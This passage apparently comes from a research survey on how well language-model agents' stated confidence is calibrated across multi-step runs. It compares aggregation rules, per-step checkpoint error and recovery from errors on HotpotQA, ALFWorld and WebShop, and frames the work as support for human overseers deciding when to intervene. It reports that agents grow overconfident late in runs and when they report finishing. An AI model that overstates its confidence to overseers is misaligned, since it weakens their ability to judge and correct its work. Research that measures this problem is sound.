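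Razghandi and colleagues also tried a version that used only the confidence in each chain's final answer. It did worse on all five datasets with both models tested, so the intermediate confidences added useful information. Replacing token probability with entropy usually made a modest difference, but with OLMo-2-7B on MATH it lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 30.0%, below the 42.5% for majority voting, which uses no confidence signal.

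The choice of aggregation rule mattered much less. Averaged over the five datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 58.2% and 60.0% with various weighted means, the harmonic mean and the minimum, compared with 56.1% for majority voting. But these rules can give quite different confidence values for the same chain. For the chain above, the minimum is 0.60 and the weighted mean is 0.825. King and colleagues found that such rules also differ widely in calibration. A rule that is good enough for choosing an answer can therefore still give an overseer a poor estimate of how likely that answer is to be right.

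### Why accuracy can't measure calibration here

All these papers evaluate their systems by accuracy or F1 on the root question, which can't reveal miscalibration in most of them. Suppose ProbTree's log-probability scores all tripled, so that a typical token probability of 0.95 became 0.86 and one of 0.87 became 0.66. Averages of the scores would also triple, so ProbTree would give the same answers. CER's answers wouldn't change if every confidence were halved. PruneRAG would build the same trees from distorted confidences if its threshold were adjusted to match. Only BeamAggR's answers could change under this kind of distortion, and only when candidate answers have close scores.

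An error in confidence affects ProbTree's answers when it differs between sources. In the Harvard example, the answer at the root was wrong because confidence in memory rose while confidence in retrieved text stayed the same. Such differences seem likely in practice, because a model that copies a sentence from a retrieved paragraph will probably give the copied tokens a high probability, even if the paragraph is about the wrong person.

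The ablations test this only indirectly, since removing or replacing a confidence signal usually changes other things as well. Other experiments changed the sub-answers without manipulating confidence. Khan and colleagues gave BLIP-2 sub-questions written by people. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.1% when BLIP-2 saw the sub-questions without answers, to 83.9% when it had to answer them itself, and to 89.8% when they came with correct answers. BLIP-2's own sub-answers thus added nothing on average. In a system like that, even perfect node confidence would help only if the system used it to discard or correct bad sub-answers.

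Of the studies described so far, Wu and colleagues' training experiment comes closest to measuring calibration jointly at the steps and the final answer. A similar measurement should be possible for question trees, because MuSiQue builds its questions from simpler ones with known answers. A researcher could use those answers to separately recalibrate ProbTree's confidence in answers from memory and in answers from retrieved text, then rerun the same trees and count how many root answers change and how many of those changes are corrections.

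## Agent runs that record confidence at every step

An agent works on a task by taking actions, such as searching or clicking, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. It can state a confidence at every step, and many test environments record whether the task succeeded. Researchers can therefore compare the confidence at each step directly with the outcome, which the question-answering papers didn't attempt.

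### A forecast at every step

Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions. The agent could look up a page or give its answer, and had at most six steps. At each step it stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that its final answer would be right. The runs averaged 3.2 steps, which gave 954 checkpoints, and 66% of the runs succeeded.

To measure calibration, they pair every forecast with the outcome of its run and compute ECE over all the pairs. They call this trajectory-checkpoint ECE, or checkpoint error for short. A successful run with forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 contributes three pairs, each with an outcome of 1. The final outcome is the right target because the agent was forecasting it, not judging a single step.

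| Estimate | Checkpoint error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated chance of success, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Running product of action confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number alone | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

The last row is a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. It has less than half the checkpoint error of the agent's own forecasts, but it isn't very informative. About 63% of checkpoints belong to successful runs, so a constant forecast of 0.63 would have a Brier score of 0.234. The step-number baseline and the running product score only slightly better than that, and the agent's raw forecasts score worse.

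The comparison also favors the baseline, which, unlike the agent, learned from the outcomes of other runs. With 300 runs, the difference in checkpoint error between the two could be due to chance. Among the estimates available during a run, only the running product kept an advantage over the step number after correction for the number of comparisons, and only in ranking.

### Opposite errors that cancel

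The checkpoint error combines all the steps, which hides a large change over the course of a run. The last column of this table gives the signed gap after recalibration.

| Step | Runs reaching it | Success rate | Stated chance of success | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 66% | 49% | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 66% | 63% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 68% | 84% | +0.16 | +0.01 |
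| 4 | 55 | 35% | 62% | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 28% | 56% | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 13% | 45% | +0.32 | +0.41 |

The agent is underconfident at the first step and becomes overconfident later. These errors nearly cancel, so the signed gap averaged over all 954 checkpoints is only about +0.01.

The agent is overconfident late in a run even though it lowers its stated chance of success after step 3, from 0.84 to 0.45. Most of the easy questions are finished by then, and the success rate of the remaining runs falls more, from 68% to 13%. The agent seems to underestimate how much less likely success is when it is still searching at step 5.

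Recalibration cut the checkpoint error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence in place. Lin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which can't take the step number into account. At steps 2 and 4 the agent stated almost the same average chance of success (0.63 and 0.62), but the success rates were 66% and 35%. More than 850 of the checkpoints come from the first three steps, so the correction fits those, and it widens the gap between stated confidence and success rate at step 6.

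A separate correction for each step would need many more long runs. Of the 300 runs, 201 had exactly three steps and only 55 went further. Fifteen runs reached step 6, and two of them succeeded. For steps 4 to 6 together, the gap was +0.29, with a 95% interval from +0.14 to +0.42, which makes overconfidence fairly certain but leaves its size uncertain.

Reporting the ECE of the worst step doesn't solve the problem, because ECE tends to be too high in small groups. In a simulation with the same group sizes, a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step typically had a worst-step ECE 2.2 times its pooled ECE. The ratio for the agent's raw forecasts was 2.3, so it is not evidence of a problem. The signed gap needs less data and shows the direction of the error.

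The agent's apparent calibration also depends on how the checkpoints are grouped. Grouping them by fraction of the run completed makes the agent look overconfident in the first quarter. However, a three-step run has no checkpoint in its first quarter, so this group contains only the opening steps of the 55 longer runs, most of which failed. This grouping also requires the run's final length, which an overseer doesn't know while the agent is still running.

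### A stronger model and longer runs

Lin and colleagues repeated the test on the same questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. It answered 72% correctly, but its checkpoint error was 0.248, twice that of Qwen. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.25 early in the run and by 0.61 late, although only 13 checkpoints fell in the late group. The early figure implies an average forecast of about 0.96. Gemini's forecasts were barely more cautious than those of an agent that always claimed certainty, which would have had an error of about 0.28. They still ranked successful runs above failed ones better than the step number did, but the step number was no better than chance for runs this short.

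Longer runs came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk. Each run had a limit of 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a planner that can compute how many actions remain from any state. Lin and colleagues used it to label every step, counting an action as right if it didn't increase that number.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
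| Success rate | 51% | 32% |
| Gap in stated chance of success, steps 1–10 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Gap in stated chance of success, steps 41–50 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
| Gap in action confidence, steps 1–10 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Gap in action confidence, steps 41–50 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| Checkpoint error: stated / product / step number | 0.209 / 0.193 / 0.021 | 0.650 / 0.093 / 0.009 |
| AUROC: stated / product / step number | 0.533 / 0.732 / 0.755 | 0.293 / 0.662 / 0.768 |

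Forecasts again became more overconfident late in the run. Confidence in single actions was too low throughout, so an overseer can't infer the calibration of one signal from the other. The way actions were labeled may explain some of this underconfidence. About 96% of actions pass, including those that achieve nothing, and a model that gives a pointless action 0.7 may be judging whether the action helps.

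Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, which Lin and colleagues take to mean that a monitor would do better to ignore its forecasts. The figure pools all the steps, however. Llama's average forecast rose from roughly 0.6 early on to more than 0.8 at the end, and almost none of the runs that lasted that long succeeded. That alone would push a pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the forecasts ranked runs sensibly at any given step. Pooling also raises the step number's score as a predictor, because failed runs tend to use up all 50 steps and so a late checkpoint usually belongs to a failure. But the step number can't help an overseer choose between two runs that are both at step 20.

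Recalibrating Llama's forecasts reduced the checkpoint error to less than 0.001 by assigning nearly every checkpoint the same value, about 0.11, like the constant rule in the first section.

### How strongly the steps depend on each other

The theory section showed that when steps are positively dependent, the product of their average accuracies underestimates the chance that all of them are right. Lin and colleagues measured this in two settings. In one, Qwen2.5-32B answered sets of four unrelated questions, either in one shared conversation or in separate ones, with 150 sets per condition. A set counted as a success only if all four answers were right.

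| Questions | Accuracy per question | All four right | Accuracy to the fourth power | ECE per question | ECE of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 78% | 42% | 37% | 0.175 | 0.420 |
| GSM8K, separate | 79% | 38% | 39% | 0.184 | 0.528 |
| TriviaQA, shared | 74% | 29% | 30% | 0.159 | 0.361 |
| TriviaQA, separate | 73% | 29% | 28% | 0.203 | 0.466 |

Errors are nearly uncorrelated except in the first row, where the average correlation was 0.09, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The large errors in the last column therefore come from overconfidence about individual questions. In the first row, the product of stated confidences averaged 0.84, while the product of the actual accuracies was 0.37. The figures of +0.47 and +0.05 in the theory section come from this row.

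A simple statistical model corrected much of the miscalibration. It predicted success from the mean, minimum, maximum, product and number of the stated confidences, and reduced ECE to between 0.04 and 0.18. Its inputs didn't include how errors depend on each other, so the improvement supports the view that dependence wasn't the main problem.

These questions were unrelated by design, so they are weak evidence about agents, whose later actions use the results of earlier ones. The dependence was clearer on ALFWorld. For Qwen, the correlation between an action being right and all earlier actions being right was 0.04 with the lenient label, 0.18 when an action counted as right if the environment allowed it, and 0.40 when it had to bring the goal closer. These correlations are among repeated runs of the same game, so differences in difficulty between games don't explain them.

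With the lenient label, the product of average accuracies was 0.49 at 20 steps, while the actual probability of an error-free run up to that point was 0.62. At 50 steps the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. The product was too low, as the theory predicts, and at 50 steps it was about half the true value. The theoretical bound on the error was still useful at 20 steps (0.23, against an actual error of 0.13) but not at 50 (0.76).

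The product of *stated* confidences can be too high or too low. It was much too high for the four-question sets. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the gap in the table implies an average confidence of about 0.74 in early actions. Ten such confidences multiply to 0.05, although half the runs succeeded. On HotpotQA, the product began well above the success rate, because at step 1 it covers only one action, and then fell below it. Its checkpoint error of 0.084 is therefore also lowered by overestimates and underestimates that cancel.

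### Last, mean, minimum or product

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared several ways to turn an agent's action confidences into one score for the run. Five models, including GPT-5.1, attempted 100 tasks on each of several benchmarks. The table gives AUROC for GPT-5.1 with the simplest of three prompts. WebShop is a simulated online store, and REAL consists of copies of real websites.

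| Score for the run | WebShop | ALFWorld | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last confidence | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.424 |
| Mean | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.526 |
| Minimum | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.564 |
| Product | 0.781 | 0.909 | 0.503 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.712 | 0.916 | 0.540 |
| 1 ÷ number of steps | 0.735 | 0.957 | 0.529 |

No rule was best everywhere, and the ranking of the rules also changed with the model and the prompt. The rules in the last two rows don't use confidence. On ALFWorld they do slightly better than the product of the actual step confidences, because failed runs are longer and a product shrinks with every factor. The product can therefore get a high AUROC just by tracking the number of steps. Run length probably also explains much of the product's ranking ability in Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs.

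Matsnev defines the product as a geometric mean, which would largely remove this effect of length, but the published figures fit an ordinary product. With random numbers on ALFWorld, ECE was 0.565 at a success rate of 57.5%, so the scores must have been close to zero, whereas geometric means of random numbers would have stayed near 0.4.

Multiplying the confidences from every step of a long run tends to give a score near zero, which looks well calibrated when the agent nearly always fails. This explains why the product's calibration varied so much. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on only 8% of WebShop tasks, and with one of the prompts the product had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.769 for the last confidence. DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded on 71% of ALFWorld tasks with another prompt, and there the product had an ECE of 0.625. King and colleagues got good results with the product on subclaims that all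 had to be true, but not every action in a long run has to be right.

The confidence at the last step, which an overseer would see when the agent reports that it has finished, was too high for all five models on every benchmark. For GPT-5.1, the ECE of this final confidence was between 0.24 and 0.66.

Matsnev used the maximum only for the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants. One of the prompts asked for this uncertainty at each step, so that the agent could request clarification. On REAL, the highest such uncertainty in a run had an AUROC of 0.16 for predicting success with GPT-5.1. A value this far below 0.5 is informative, since higher uncertainty should go with failure. Reversing the score gives 0.84, about the same as the mean action confidence under that prompt (0.86). Matsnev, however, describes these uncertainty scores as weak predictors.

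Asking for more of these judgments may distract the agent. Average success was 28.6% when the agent had to report only its confidence in each action. It fell to 27.8% when the agent could also see its earlier confidences, and to 27.0% when it also had to rate the clarity of the request. With about 2,500 runs per prompt, differences this small could be due to chance.

### Carrying uncertainty forward

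A mean or a product treats every step alike, although doubt at a turning point matters more than doubt about a harmless search. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step a weight and combine the results as a root mean square:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

Here $U_i$ is the uncertainty of step $i$, computed from the average log-probability of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and action, and $W_i$ is the weight. Squaring makes the most uncertain steps count for more. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 and weights of 1, the score is 0.49, compared with a mean of 0.40. Doubling the third step's weight raises the score to 0.94, and halving that weight lowers the score to 0.28. Dividing by $N$ keeps the score from growing just because a run is long.

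The weights depend on two distances, which a small language model estimates. One is between the original question and the agent's work so far, and the other is between an action and its result. A large distance suggests that the agent has drifted off course. In the full version, a hidden Markov model uses these distances to infer whether the run is on track, moderately off track or badly off track. Training it requires runs that people have labeled with these states.

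For an agent based on Llama 3 8B, the weights raised AUROC from 0.58 to 0.79 on StrategyQA, from 0.72 to 0.77 on HotpotQA and from 0.62 to 0.67 on MMLU. They made no difference for GPT-4o on HotpotQA. Using the distances as weights, without the trained model, worked almost as well. It worked better than the trained model on StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B (0.81 against 0.78). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from detecting drift. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well the distances predict failure without token probabilities, so the contribution of confidence is uncertain.

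Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, start from information theory. They split the uncertainty about decision $y_t$ into a part that belongs to the current step and a part that it inherits from earlier decisions:

$$H(y_t) = H(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) + I(y_t;\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

$H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about the current one. Suppose two people share a name, an agent is equally likely to look up either of them, and each person's page leads it to a different answer with certainty. The entropy of the answer is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ before the agent chooses a page and zero afterward. All of that entropy is inherited from the choice of page, so a measure based on the last step alone would show no uncertainty.

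Computing the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might take. UProp instead samples several possible decisions at each step, carries out one of them, and measures how far the others lie from it. The greater these distances, the more uncertainty later steps inherit. The final score is an average over several complete runs of the same task. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating runs may not be feasible when actions have side effects, such as deleting a file.

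The shortcut loses part of what the formula measures, because it measures only how much earlier decisions vary, not whether they would lead to different later ones. Two different searches that find the same page would still add inherited uncertainty, even though their mutual information with the answer is zero. An agent that picks the same wrong person in every sample would add no inherited uncertainty. Duan and colleagues nevertheless report AUROC gains of 2.3% to 11% over methods that measure each step separately and then combine the results. Their tests included HotpotQA, StrategyQA and operating-system tasks.

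Neither SAUP nor UProp produces a probability of success, and both papers evaluate their scores by ranking. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (2026) aims for a calibrated probability. According to Lin and colleagues, it computes features of the whole run, from its overall course to its stability at small scales, and a simple model trained on past outcomes converts them into a confidence. Its developers tested both calibration and ranking on eight benchmarks, including transfer to new kinds of tasks. A model trained on outcomes can easily learn that long runs tend to fail, so it would be useful to know how much the method improves on predictions from the number of steps alone. Lin and colleagues didn't include the method in their own experiments.

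Learning from past outcomes takes few runs if the aim is only to improve average calibration. In the HotpotQA experiment, 25 labeled runs were enough to improve on the agent's raw forecasts in about three quarters of random trials, and 200 were enough in almost all of them. More labels didn't improve the ranking.

### Recovery from errors

Multiplying step confidences doesn't account for an agent's ability to correct its mistakes, such as by repeating a failed search or putting down an object it wrongly picked up. The agent's stated chance of success can account for these corrections.

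On ALFWorld, the agents often repaired their mistakes but rarely completed the task after making one. Qwen took at least one step away from the goal in 201 of its 512 runs. It later got back to where it had been, as measured by the planner, in 60% of those runs, but succeeded in only 10% of them. Llama got back in 63% of such runs and succeeded in 8%. The published totals imply that runs without a backward step succeeded 78% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Even a run with no "wrong" step could therefore fail, probably because the agent used up its 50 steps on actions that achieved nothing.

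Lin and colleagues conclude that agents lose these runs because repairs use up the step budget. Game difficulty could also explain the losses, since harder games would produce both more errors and more failures. Comparing runs of the same game with and without an error would help separate the two explanations. In the AppWorld tests described in the theory section, however, many runs succeeded with the original error still in place, so the effect of an error depends on the task.

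Action confidence was little help in predicting these errors. Qwen's first backward step came about a third of the way through the run, and its average confidence in that action was 0.86, which is higher than its usual confidence in early actions. Llama's came about a fifth of the way through, with an average confidence of 0.84, which is about usual for its early actions. An overseer who reviewed only the least confident actions would probably have missed many of these errors.

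Recovery also affects what an overseer should do with a forecast. An agent that opened the wrong file and one that sent an email to the wrong person may both have a 40% chance of success. If stepping in would raise the first agent's chance to 80% and leave the second's at 40%, only the first run is worth interrupting. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage as the expected value of stepping in minus the expected value of letting the agent continue. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast provides only the 40%. An overseer can learn the 80% only from runs in which someone stepped in.
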